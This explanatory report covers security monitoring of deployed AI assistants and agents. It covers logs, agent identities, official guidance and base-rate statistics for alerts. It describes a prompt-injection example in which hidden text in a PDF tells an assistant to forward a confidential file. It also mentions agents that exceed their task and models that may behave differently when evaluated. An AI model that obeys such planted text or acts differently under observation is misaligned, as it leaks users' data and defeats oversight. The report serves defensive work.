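# Monitoring Deployed AI Systems and Access to Them to Detect Intrusions

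## What a deployed AI system records about its users and its behaviour

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring it, repeatedly or continuously, after an organisation has put it into use. Monitoring relies on logs, which are stored, time-stamped records of events. Some entries record the model's work, such as the questions people type, the answers they get, the files the system reads and the actions it takes. Others are access records, which identify the account that reached the system, the device and application it used, and the time. Operators keep logs for many reasons, including billing and legal compliance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, sorts monitoring into six categories, one of which is security.

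Security monitoring aims to detect intrusions, in which someone or something enters or uses a system without permission. Companies have monitored sign-ins for decades to catch them, but text can steer AI systems, so an outsider may get one to act without signing in. Operators also often lack access visibility, the ability to know which identities use which devices and applications. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on complained of "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices.

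### One request and the records it leaves

A company's employees might use an AI assistant on their laptops and phones. The assistant calls a hosted model, which runs on an outside provider's computers. It can search the company's internal documents and send email, so it is an agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools as well as answering. A sales employee might use her phone to ask the assistant to summarise the renewal terms in a customer's contract and email the summary to the customer's purchasing manager.

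The system made the first record when she signed in, before she sent the request. Microsoft's Entra service handles sign-ins for companies. Microsoft describes the core of a sign-in entry as the identity that signed in, the client application it used and the resource it reached. The entry also includes a location. She types no password for the rest of the afternoon because her phone renews its permission in the background. Entra logs those renewals separately and merges identical ones into a single row.

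Next, the model receives her sentence together with whatever the assistant adds, such as standing instructions and earlier turns of the conversation. A draft open standard for logging these calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, has fields for the conversation, the model and the number of tokens (fragments of words) going in and out. It leaves out the text itself unless the operator opts in, because the text is likely to contain personal data. With those default settings, a log can show that the employee sent a 40-token prompt at 15:04, but not the words in it. Microsoft's audit logs for its Copilot assistant also omit the full text of prompts and responses, which investigators must fetch with a separate tool, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio,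 Microsoft puts only the identifier of the conversation thread in the audit log.

The assistant then searches the document store and retrieves the contract, perhaps with two or three other matching files. These documents also become part of the model's input. Commercial logs of this step are fairly detailed. For each file that Copilot accesses, Microsoft records an identifier, a location, a sensitivity label, whether the assistant read or modified the file, whether a policy blocked it, and whether a detector flagged possible planted instructions inside.

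OpenTelemetry provides an optional field for the text of the model's output. It also has separate fields for the reason the model stopped writing, the name of the model the company requested, and the name of the model that answered. The last field is useful to a customer who cannot inspect the provider's machines.

The assistant sends the email through a tool call, which is an agent's request to use a tool. The document search was also a tool call. A useful log entry includes the tool's name, the arguments (here the recipient and the message) and the result. Standards for recording tool calls are at the same early stage. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* uses an emailed reply to a colleague as one of its examples. The mail server keeps its own entry, whatever the AI system records.

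The last kind of record covers changes that administrators make to the assistant, rather than individual requests. They might connect a new folder, add a plugin, rewrite the standing instructions or move to a newer model. Microsoft logs changes to Copilot's settings and plugins. An organisation that runs its own model must also monitor the model files, which it can do by signing each version and checking the signature later. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, applies these integrity checks at every stage from design to operation, but runtime monitoring only from deployment onwards.

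No single log records the full sequence of events. In training material on Copilot, Microsoft warns that the assistant's audit details leave out device identity. To find out which phone someone used to access a contract through Copilot, an investigator has to match the assistant's log, which records the document, with the sign-in log, which records the device.

### Accounts, keys and tokens

An identity is the account under which a person, program or agent acts. A credential proves that identity and can be stolen. The sales employee signs in to her personal account with a password and a second factor, such as a code on her phone. Programs also have accounts, and they sign in with a certificate or a stored secret, with no human present. Entra logs their sign-ins separately from those of people.

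AI services also use keys and tokens as credentials. A key is a long string that a program sends with each request, and it typically works until someone revokes it. If the company's assistant uses one key to reach the hosted model, the provider cannot tell the employees apart unless the company sends a label for each. A token is a temporary credential that the sign-in service issues after checking the password, and the phone then sends it instead of the password. Anyone who copies the token can often use it too, without the password or the second factor.

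Agents fit this scheme awkwardly. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) argues that account systems presume long-lived human users whom the system checks once and then trusts for the session, whereas agents may exist briefly and change what they do quickly. In practice an agent can act in several ways:

- Under its own identity, for instance when the assistant re-indexes documents overnight with no user involved.
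- On behalf of a user. Microsoft requires two authorisations here, one for the agent and one from the user who consents.
- Through a user account of its own, so that it works as what Microsoft calls a "digital worker".
- With the employee's own session and no identity of its own, in which case the log shows only her.

The last arrangement is the most troublesome for an investigator. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that agents often act indistinguishably from users, and recommends explicit delegation, in which an agent proves whose authority it is acting under and remains identifiable as a separate party. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for time-limited credentials that an agent cannot pass on. Products have begun to distinguish agents from users. Microsoft's audit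 entries, for example, now include a field that marks whether the actor was an agent. There is still no settled common practice. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project on telling agents from people and linking each agent's actions to a user. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in November 2026.

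With some work, an investigator can trace an action that a user delegated to an agent. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber staged a case in May 2026 that closely resembles the sales employee's request. An agent acting for a human user sent an outside executive an email with the subject "Here is your invoice". The mail log identified the agent and the user, but the internet address in it belonged to Microsoft's own infrastructure and did not show where the request had started. Graeber took the identifier of the agent's token from the same log entry, looked it up in the log of calls to Microsoft's programming interface, and found the true address. The sign-in log, under the same identifier, showed the agent's name, its permissions and when it received the token, which was 20 seconds before the email went out.

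No field marks an action as done on a user's behalf, so Graeber had to infer this from two other fields combined. The device identifier was also blank, so the logs showed an address and an operating system but did not identify the machine. Even so, this was a favourable case, because Graeber had created the activity and had every log available. Some agents accept requests from people who have not signed in, and TechInformed notes that these agents' activity is harder to trace to a named user.

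### Intrusion, misuse, malfunction and drift

Suppose the company finds that its assistant has emailed a confidential contract to a stranger. Someone may have stolen the sales employee's credential, which is an intrusion. She may have sent the contract herself before leaving for a competitor, which is misuse, meaning harmful or forbidden use by someone who has permission to use the system. The model may have confused two customers with similar names, which is a malfunction that nobody intended. Or the error may be part of drift, a change in a system's inputs or behaviour compared with an earlier period. For example, the assistant may have sent short summaries in the past but increasingly attached whole files since a model update in the spring.

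The email looks the same in all four cases, so investigators have to use the surrounding records to tell them apart. Microsoft advises them to establish first who used the system, when, and through which service, then what the system accessed, and only then to weigh the alerts. Drift is different because no single request reveals it. To detect it, an operator needs a baseline, which is a description of normal activity to compare new activity against.

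An intruder who uses a valid credential is hard to detect from the content of prompts and responses. Signed in as the sales employee, an intruder can ask for the renewal terms of the company's ten largest customers, and she might ask the same thing before a Monday meeting. The prompt contains no attack, her account may open the documents, and the answer is accurate, so a monitor that reads the whole exchange may find nothing wrong. Any clues are in the access records, such as an unfamiliar laptop, a city she is not in, or an hour at which she never works. These can all have innocent explanations, and a careful intruder can avoid some of them. The logged address may also be out of date, because when certain server-side applications renew a token, Microsoft logs the address from which the user first obtained it, not the address the renewal came from.

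Prompt injection is text planted in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a supplier's PDF in the document store includes a line in white type telling any AI assistant to forward the renewal file to an outside address. When the sales employee asks her harmless question, the search returns the PDF, and the line enters the model's input next to her request. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews a proposal that attributes the underlying problem to the model's design, because tool definitions and user instructions reach the model as the same kind of token despite their different security implications. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between influence and authority. A retrieved document may supply facts that influence what an agent does, but it has no authority to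 approve anything. The model itself does not enforce this distinction.

Identity checks do not close this gap. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the standard protocol confirms that a token is valid and covers the requested action, but that an attacker's text can still induce a correctly authenticated agent to use its privileges on the wrong target. The access records of such an attack look normal because they show the right employee, phone and agent. The evidence is in the retrieved document and in a tool call that the employee's request does not explain.

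An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker's involvement. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and can process them locally or through a hosted service. Either method produces the report, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another party, and permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it. Completing the task is therefore poor evidence that the agent stayed within its permissions.

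Threats thus differ in where they are likely to leave evidence. One entry in the table below concerns copying a model, which an outsider can do by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers.

| Threat | Record most likely to show it | What might stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Sign-in and device | A device, place or hour new to that account |
| Insider | Retrieved documents | Files outside the person's usual work, or far more of them |
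| Prompt injection | Retrieved documents, read alongside tool calls | An action that a document asked for and the user did not |
| Copying a model through its answers | Input and output, counted per account or key | Very many queries that cover a subject systematically |
| Tampering with the model or its data | Changes to settings, stored data and model files | An edit nobody approved, or a file whose signature fails |
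| Agent exceeding its task | Tool calls | A tool, file or recipient that the request did not require |

These are only likelihoods. The fourth row is less reliable when an intruder spreads queries over many accounts, and the second is less reliable when an insider steals slowly.

### Why testing before release cannot replace monitoring

The tests developers run before release catch many problems, but they cannot detect later intrusions, such as someone stealing the sales employee's password a year after the last test. They can also miss faults in the model's own behaviour, partly because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose the assistant picks the wrong recipient once in 10,000 requests. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. At 20,000 requests a day, the fault would occur about twice daily.

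The deployed system also differs somewhat from the one that was tested. Rao and colleagues observe that most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real interactions. In the running example, employees find uses that the testers did not anticipate, the document store fills with new files, and an administrator connects the assistant to the calendar. Each change adds inputs or actions that no earlier test covered. The provider may also update the hosted model. Rao and colleagues add that researchers have found that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in deployment.

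## What official guidance says to monitor

Much of the official advice on monitoring AI systems derives from *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines are voluntary, as is most of what followed. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, whose logging duties do not begin until December 2027.

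### Behaviour and inputs in the 2023 guidelines

NCSC and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for providers, the organisations that develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service. The guidance covers monitoring a system's behaviour and its inputs separately. To monitor behaviour, providers should measure outputs and performance closely enough to notice sudden and gradual changes that affect security, and should be able to identify possible intrusions as well as natural drift. To monitor inputs, they should log the prompts and queries that people send, within the limits of privacy law, so that they can audit the system and investigate a compromise. This could include detecting inputs that attackers have designed to fool the model, or that differ markedly from its training data.

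In the sales example, measuring behaviour might alert the company that its assistant has started attaching whole files to emails. The company could then use the stored prompts to help find the requests that led to this. Neither item covers sign-ins, though. NCSC's guidance on access is mostly about restricting it, which is little help in spotting an intruder with a stolen password.

In the guidelines, NCSC also wants providers to treat the logs themselves as sensitive data and protect their confidentiality, integrity and availability. An intruder with access to the logs could read every user's prompts or, if able to edit them, remove evidence of the intrusion. NCSC also wants providers to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, which matters to companies that rely on hosted models.

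*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a chapter of an EU-hosted course, sets out four steps for measuring drift. The operator chooses two periods to compare, summarises the data from each (in a histogram, for instance), calculates how far apart the summaries are, and tests whether chance could explain the gap. The chapter deliberately omits the monitoring of networks, access control and application usage because these are not specific to AI. That is reasonable in a course on AI, but a team that followed only this chapter would have no access records to check after a password theft.

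### More specific advice for operators

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with six partner agencies, including CISA and NCSC. It expands the deployment and operation parts of the 2023 guidelines and recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts. For the sales assistant, the loose term "intermediate states" could mean the files it retrieved and the tools it called, which the company can log, or the numerical activity inside the hosted model, which only the provider can see.

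NSA also advises operators to watch the model's architecture and settings for unauthorised changes. Very frequent or repetitive inputs are another warning sign, because they can come from an automated attack. NSA also recommends setting alerts for "oracle-style" attempts, in which an attacker sends repeated queries and learns something from each answer.

NSA's advice on access goes further than the 2023 guidelines. The agency recommends that operators monitor for fraudulent sign-in attempts and, if possible, use a system that tracks how people use their credentials. It also recommends that they regularly check every device with privileged access for signs of compromise, encrypt their logs, and keep backups that nobody can alter.

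However, the NSA's advice is mainly for organisations that run someone else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. It excludes those that only use AI systems others have deployed, such as a company that buys a finished assistant like Copilot. A company that builds an assistant around a hosted model falls between these two cases.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers more of these companies. An organisation that only uses third-party AI components is likely to count as a "system operator", and several of the monitoring provisions apply to system operators. The code is voluntary, but it marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should".

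Only one of the code's four provisions on monitoring behaviour is a requirement: system operators shall log system and user actions to support compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. The code only recommends analysing those logs for anomalies and security breaches, so an organisation could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. It also recommends tracking performance over time and monitoring the system's internal states where that would help.

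The code also recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to standing instructions and other settings, which they "may" share with operators. A company that buys its assistant may therefore have no way to check whether the vendor rewrote the instructions the day before an incident.

ETSI (2025), a European standards body, turned the UK code into a standard, EN 304 223. It appeared as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European standard that December, with the monitoring provisions essentially unchanged. ETSI also has a companion specification for assessing whether a system conforms. Because logging user actions is a "shall" and examining the logs is a "should", an assessor could presumably fail a company for not logging, but could only advise it to examine the logs.

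RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* gives separate advice for running AI systems that are products for outsiders and those that are internal tools for staff. It advises monitoring both for unauthorised access and misuse. For internal tools, it also recommends automatically detecting anomalous network traffic and regularly auditing interactions with the model's interface. For products, it recommends giving each application its own token, with the fewest privileges that the application needs. Separate tokens also let operators tell applications apart in the logs. RAND doesn't list this control for internal tools, although it would be just as useful there.

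### Guidance on agents

These documents contain little guidance on agents. None of them lists tool calls among the records to keep, though the UK code's "system actions" would presumably include them. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, gives more detail in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The logging entry, which Prompt Risk DB reproduces, recommends recording an agent's identity, intermediate steps and decisions, data access, tool use, and any commands to install software. Recording the agent's identity would help when it works inside an employee's session. MITRE also suggests that logging may deter attackers who want to stay hidden.

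US federal agencies must apply NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to their systems. Under one of these controls, an audit record should establish what happened, when and where it happened, what caused it, how it ended, and who or what was involved. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" that would adapt the catalogue to AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

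### How the advice compares

The table groups the recommendations by the type of record they concern. A dash means that there is no specific recommendation.

| Record | NCSC | NSA | UK government and ETSI | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Log and monitor prompts and queries | Log; watch for very frequent or repetitive inputs | No separate item, but user actions would include prompts | Audit interactions with the model's interface |
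| Outputs | Measure for sudden and gradual changes | Log | Analyse logs to check that outputs are still as desired | Detect anomalous or unsafe outputs |
| Internal steps | – | Log intermediate states | Monitor internal states where this helps security | – |
| Settings and standing instructions | Track versions of models and prompts | Watch for unauthorised changes | Developers keep a log of changes | Check software configurations for weaknesses |
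| Sign-ins and credentials | Restrict access | Watch for fraudulent sign-ins; track credential use if possible | Log user actions | Monitor for unauthorised access |
| The logs themselves | Protect as sensitive data | Encrypt; keep unalterable backups | – | Store securely |

The guidance in the columns overlaps a good deal, but the sources are not independent. NSA and its partners set out to expand the 2023 guidelines, the UK government built its code on them, and ETSI adopted the code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which also published the guidelines, lists RAND as a contributor, along with AI companies such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

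Such agreement is evidence that experts consider these practices sensible, but the documents include no measurements of how many intrusions the practices catch. The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its consultation endorsed its plan and that support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%, but these figures only measure opinion. RAND's guidance on the AI lifecycle ranks controls by how much risk they might remove. RAND calculated the ranking from weighted lists of threats, without observing any attacks, and offers it only as a starting point.

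### Zero trust and access visibility

The AI guidance covers access visibility mainly through zero trust, a general approach to security. Companies used to trust most devices inside their own network. Under zero trust, they check every access request, including those from inside the network. NSA recommends this approach for AI systems and tells operators to assume that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* includes a related principle, "Monitor and log user activity", but the methods for doing this come from general IT security.

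NIST's version of the scheme is SP 800-207, by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*. Suppose the company applies it to its document store, and the sales employee uses her phone to open the customer's contract directly, without the assistant. Explanations of the scheme by Rolling Thunder Security and by the training company behind CyberDefenders' *Zero Trust Architecture* suggest roughly this sequence:

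1. Her request reaches the policy enforcement point, a gateway that can open or block the connection to the document store.
2. The gateway passes the details to the policy administrator, a program that consults the policy engine.
3. The policy engine applies the company's rules, using information from other systems. These include the identity system, device monitoring, activity logs and feeds of known threats.
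4. The policy engine grants or denies access, and logs its decision. It can also revoke access that it granted earlier.
5. The policy administrator relays the decision to the gateway, which opens or blocks the connection.

NIST's draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists factors that can inform an access decision: the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location, and whether the behaviour is consistent with past behaviour. The assessment continues after the session opens. If the same account starts opening hundreds of contracts, the engine can cut it off, even if each request would have looked acceptable on its own.

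The logged decision is valuable because it can connect the person, the device and the document in one place, which Copilot's audit log does not. Denials are useful too, because if a thief tries the sales employee's password on an unfamiliar laptop and the engine refuses, the company still has a record of the attempt. But an entry that contained only "granted" or "denied", without the device and location behind the decision, would be of little help.

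Under zero trust, an intruder who controls the employee's own phone may still pass every check, and so may an agent acting on a prompt injection. If the assistant fetches documents under its own account, the engine assesses the assistant, and the engine's log may not record which employee made the request. NIST's scheme can handle requesters that are not people, but it cannot recover the name of a user whom the assistant never identified.

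NIST suggests that organisations introduce zero trust principles in steps and run old and new systems side by side during the transition, according to SecurityWeek. Requests to the old systems may not produce these decision records, so a company could have good visibility into access to its new AI assistant but poor visibility into access to the file server that the assistant reads.

CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, written for US federal agencies and updated in 2023, covers identity, devices, networks, applications and data, and grades each from "traditional" to "optimal". Visibility and analytics are part of the assessment in all five areas. For identity, staff at a "traditional" agency examine activity logs by hand, while an "optimal" agency automatically analyses user activity across the organisation, including unusual behaviour.

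### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding duties on logging and monitoring, but the duties described below cover only "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, or AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An assistant that summarises sales contracts would not normally qualify, but it probably would if the company also used it to rank job applicants.

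The act assigns duties to providers, which develop a system and put it on the market or into service, and to deployers, which use one in their work. ETSI notes that the operators in its standard can be deployers under the act, and can become providers if they change the system. Four articles matter most for monitoring:

- Article 12 concerns design. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications.
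- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, to report risks and serious incidents, and to keep the logs under their own control for at least six months.
- Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring. They must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, partly from deployers, to check that it still complies with the act.

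These duties cover more than security and are not very demanding about access records. Article 12 sets out minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not specifically require logs to record the user's identity or device. Logs must be kept for at least six months, whereas the guidance from NCSC, NSA, the UK government and ETSI sets no minimum period. But a company that deletes its logs after six months will have lost the earliest evidence of an intrusion that began eight months ago.

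The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. For machinery, the European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

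Many systems already on the market will be exempt from the logging duties for longer. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), if a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can go on selling that model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant change, because providers do that often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

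Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the new timetable does not postpone, so it has formally applied since the act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define them, so providers probably have little to do under Article 72 before December 2027.

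## Why single alerts are unreliable and what access records add

RAND and the UK government both advise operators to look for anomalies, but alerts help only if they are right often enough for someone to act on them. How often they are right depends on both how rare intrusions are and how good the detector is. Researchers calculated this relationship for ordinary computer networks decades ago, and the calculation applies to AI systems with little change.

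### Profiles of normal behaviour

Many intrusion detection systems descend from the model in Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Denning hypothesized that exploiting a system requires using it abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal the exploitation. In the model, subjects (users and programs) act on objects (files, programs and devices). Each audit record lists the subject, the action, the object, any error, the resources used and the time. The system uses these records to build profiles, which describe statistically how a subject normally uses an object, and raises an alarm when new activity differs too much from the profile.

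The sales employee from the earlier example would be a subject, and the company's document store would be an object. Her profile might show about 20 documents a day, on weekdays, from one laptop and one phone. The assistant could also have a profile if it has its own identity. SRI, a Californian research institute, later built a system of this type called NIDES. It learned profiles of individual users, groups, remote machines and the monitored system as a whole, and flagged significant departures from them.

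The alternative to using profiles of normal behavior is signature detection, which looks for known attack patterns. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares the two. Signatures work well for known attacks and poorly for new ones. Profiles can catch new attacks and people who abuse legitimate privileges, but an attacker may be able to train the system to treat the attack as normal. Profiles also produce alarms whenever an honest person does something new, which happens often.

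### Bayes' rule and rare intrusions

Let I stand for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is right:

P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I) / [P(I) × P(A given I) + P(not I) × P(A given not I)]

P(I) is the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious. P(A given I) is the share of malicious events that the detector catches, and P(A given not I) is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that it flags. If intrusions are rare, P(I) is tiny and P(not I) is close to 1, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. People tend to overlook this and judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

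Axelsson applied the rule to an imaginary site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million audit records a day. At ten records per event, that is 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged only one harmless event in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be right. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% would still be right. But if it caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless event in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be right. The false alarm rate therefore matters far more than the catch rate. All the anomaly detectors whose results Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates at least ten times too high for this site, though some signature detectors came close to the rate it needed.

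The numbers are similar for an AI service. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 sessions a day, one of which is malicious, and a detector that reads prompts and responses catches 90% of malicious sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. The detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and about 0.09% of its alerts would be correct. In a week, analysts would read roughly 7,000 alerts to find about six real ones.

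A large company could afford to hire people to read every alert, but they probably wouldn't stay attentive. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a figure of 12 alerts an hour for one analyst. At that speed, 1,000 alerts would take about 83 hours, or more than ten people working full days. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but cites studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

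*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes how researchers built models to detect attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate commands. The models produced far more false positives than the researchers had expected, which they later traced to the base rate. They still preferred to have analysts sift through the alerts rather than tighten the models and miss attacks. That is reasonable when there are few alerts, but Erbacher calculates that a detector with a typical error rate, checking every packet of data that enters a large network, would need about 37,000 analysts on each shift.

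Erbacher's total is so large partly because it counts packets, and operators of AI agents face a similar choice about what to count. Suppose a detector checks each tool call separately and flags 1% of harmless calls. If a session contains 50 calls and the errors are independent, about 39% of harmless sessions will contain at least one flagged call. An operator who sends every session with a flagged call to an analyst will therefore have a much higher false alarm rate per session than the detector's 1% per call. Some AI monitors, including the published tool AlignmentCheck, examine an agent's actions one at a time.

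Erbacher also found that papers use the term "false alarm rate" for several different formulas, including the share of alarms that are false. The detector in the illustration flags 1% of harmless sessions, yet 99.9% of its alarms are false. A buyer comparing products needs to know which formula each vendor uses.

Published results for AI monitors also depend heavily on the base rate researchers assume. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, reports that 60% of its best detector's alerts were right. That detector caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones, in a test set where 8.1% of runs were rogue. If only 1% of runs were rogue, about 15% of its alerts would be right. If one run in 100,000 were rogue, about one alert in 5,900 would be right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions, likewise assumes a base rate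 of 8%. Such a rate is surely too high for intrusions, though it may suit bad behaviour in general.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. When Abbasi and colleagues recalculated the results of one of their own detectors for a 2% attack rate, they got about 12 false alerts for every true one, although the detector scored well on the usual measure of accuracy.

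### Adding access records

In the example of 100,000 sessions, the company could instead send a session to an analyst only if the content detector flags it and the access records show a new device opening an application that the account has never used. Suppose this access pattern occurs in 50% of intrusions and 0.1% of harmless sessions. If the two signals are independent, false alarms fall from about 1,000 a day to about one, and about 31% of alerts are real intrusions. However, the catch rate also falls, from 90% to 45%. Over 20 working days, the analysts would see about 20 false alarms and nine real intrusions, and would miss eleven other intrusions.

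Before any alert, the odds that a session is malicious are 1 to 99,999. Content alerts are 90 times as common in malicious sessions as in harmless ones (90% against 1%), so an alert multiplies the odds by 90. The access signal is 500 times as common in malicious sessions (50% against 0.1%), so it multiplies the odds by 500. Together they multiply the odds by 45,000, to about 0.45 to 1, a probability of about 31%.

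These multipliers are called likelihood ratios. A signal that misses half of all intrusions can be worth more than one that catches nine in ten if its likelihood ratio is higher. The access signal would also be a poor alarm on its own, because it would be right only about 0.5% of the time. It is valuable because it can be combined with the other signal.

Access records are a good supplement to a content detector because they don't depend on how prompts are worded. A second content detector would analyze the same prompts as the first, so careful wording would probably get past both. The sign-in log would still show an unfamiliar device.

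However, the 50% figure is an average over different attacks. Access records look normal during a prompt injection, so a rule that requires both signals will miss the attack no matter how suspicious the content is.

### When the signals are related

Independence here requires that harmless sessions from a new device be no more likely than other harmless sessions to trigger the content detector, and that the same be true of malicious sessions. Harmless sessions often don't meet this requirement.

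For example, suppose the sales employee gets a new laptop. She opens several applications on it for the first time and asks the assistant to gather all her customer files, which the content detector flags as bulk retrieval. Or she might borrow a tablet at a trade fair, install an unfamiliar application and ask for an unusual number of contracts late at night. In each case, one innocent cause produces both signals, so the second adds much less evidence than it appears to.

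In the illustration, about 100 harmless sessions a day show the access signal. If the content detector flags 10% of those sessions instead of 1%, there are ten false alarms a day instead of one, and only about 4% of alerts are correct. If it flags all of them, there are 100 false alarms a day, and fewer than 0.5% of alerts are correct. The share of malicious sessions caught hardly changes, because one signal appears in 90% of them and the other in 50%, so both appear together in 40% to 50% whatever the correlation.

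In Abbasi and colleagues' tests on recorded agent sessions, one detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. The quality of its alerts therefore depended greatly on how many harmless sessions looked like attacks. An average false alarm rate can hide the difference between the two kinds of session.

It is also a mistake to multiply the frequencies of a new device and a first-time application to estimate how often they occur together. If 2% of harmless sessions involve a new device and 5% involve a first-time application, multiplying gives 0.1%. But if 40% of those new-device sessions also involve a first-time application, the true figure is 0.8%, so there are eight times as many harmless sessions to check.

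These false alarms also come in batches. If the company replaces 2,000 laptops on one Monday, that day's alerts may exceed a normal month's. The remedy is to add records that explain the innocent cases, such as travel bookings or the IT department's list of issued laptops. A new device missing from that list is stronger evidence of an intrusion than a new device in general, because it is rarer among harmless sessions.

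### Ranking sessions by combined evidence

Requiring both signals is crude because it discards a session with one very strong signal and keeps a session with two moderate ones. *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar, 2007) uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to derive the best way to combine detectors that each give a yes or no. For any limit on false alarms, investigators catch the most intrusions by ranking the possible combinations of signals by likelihood ratio and working down from the top until they reach the limit.

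Suppose the content detector in the illustration gives a score instead of a yes or no, and that 30% of malicious sessions get a very high score but only one in 100,000 harmless sessions does. A very high score then multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by 30,000, which is strong evidence even when the device is familiar. If analysts investigate these sessions as well as those with both signals, they catch 60% of intrusions and get about two false alarms a day. A rule that requires both signals could never catch more than 50%, however sensitive the content detector, because only half of the intrusions show the access signal. Ranking sessions can also catch a blatant prompt injection on the employee's own phone.

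The table compares the rules for this invented service. All rows assume independent signals except the one that states otherwise.

| Rule for investigating a session | False alarms a day | Alerts that are right | Intrusions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content alert | 1,000 | 0.09% | 90% |
| New device with first-time application | 100 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Either signal | 1,100 | 0.09% | 95% |
| Both signals | 1 | 31% | 45% |
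| Both signals, if the content detector flags 10% of harmless sessions with the access signal | 10 | 4% | 45% |
| Both signals, or a very high content score | 2 | 23% | 60% |

The best rule depends on the company. A company with two analysts might choose the last rule, while one that can check 100 sessions automatically, perhaps by asking the user to confirm a sign-in, could use the access signal alone. The ranking also depends on accurate likelihood ratios. An operator who treats related signals as independent, for example, will rank employees with new laptops highest.

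### Detecting slow changes

The analysis so far has considered each session separately. But an intruder with a stolen password may use it for weeks, and evidence that is weak on any one day can add up over that time. Axelsson concedes that someone who poses as another user probably leaves many more records than the ten per intrusion assumed in the calculation above.

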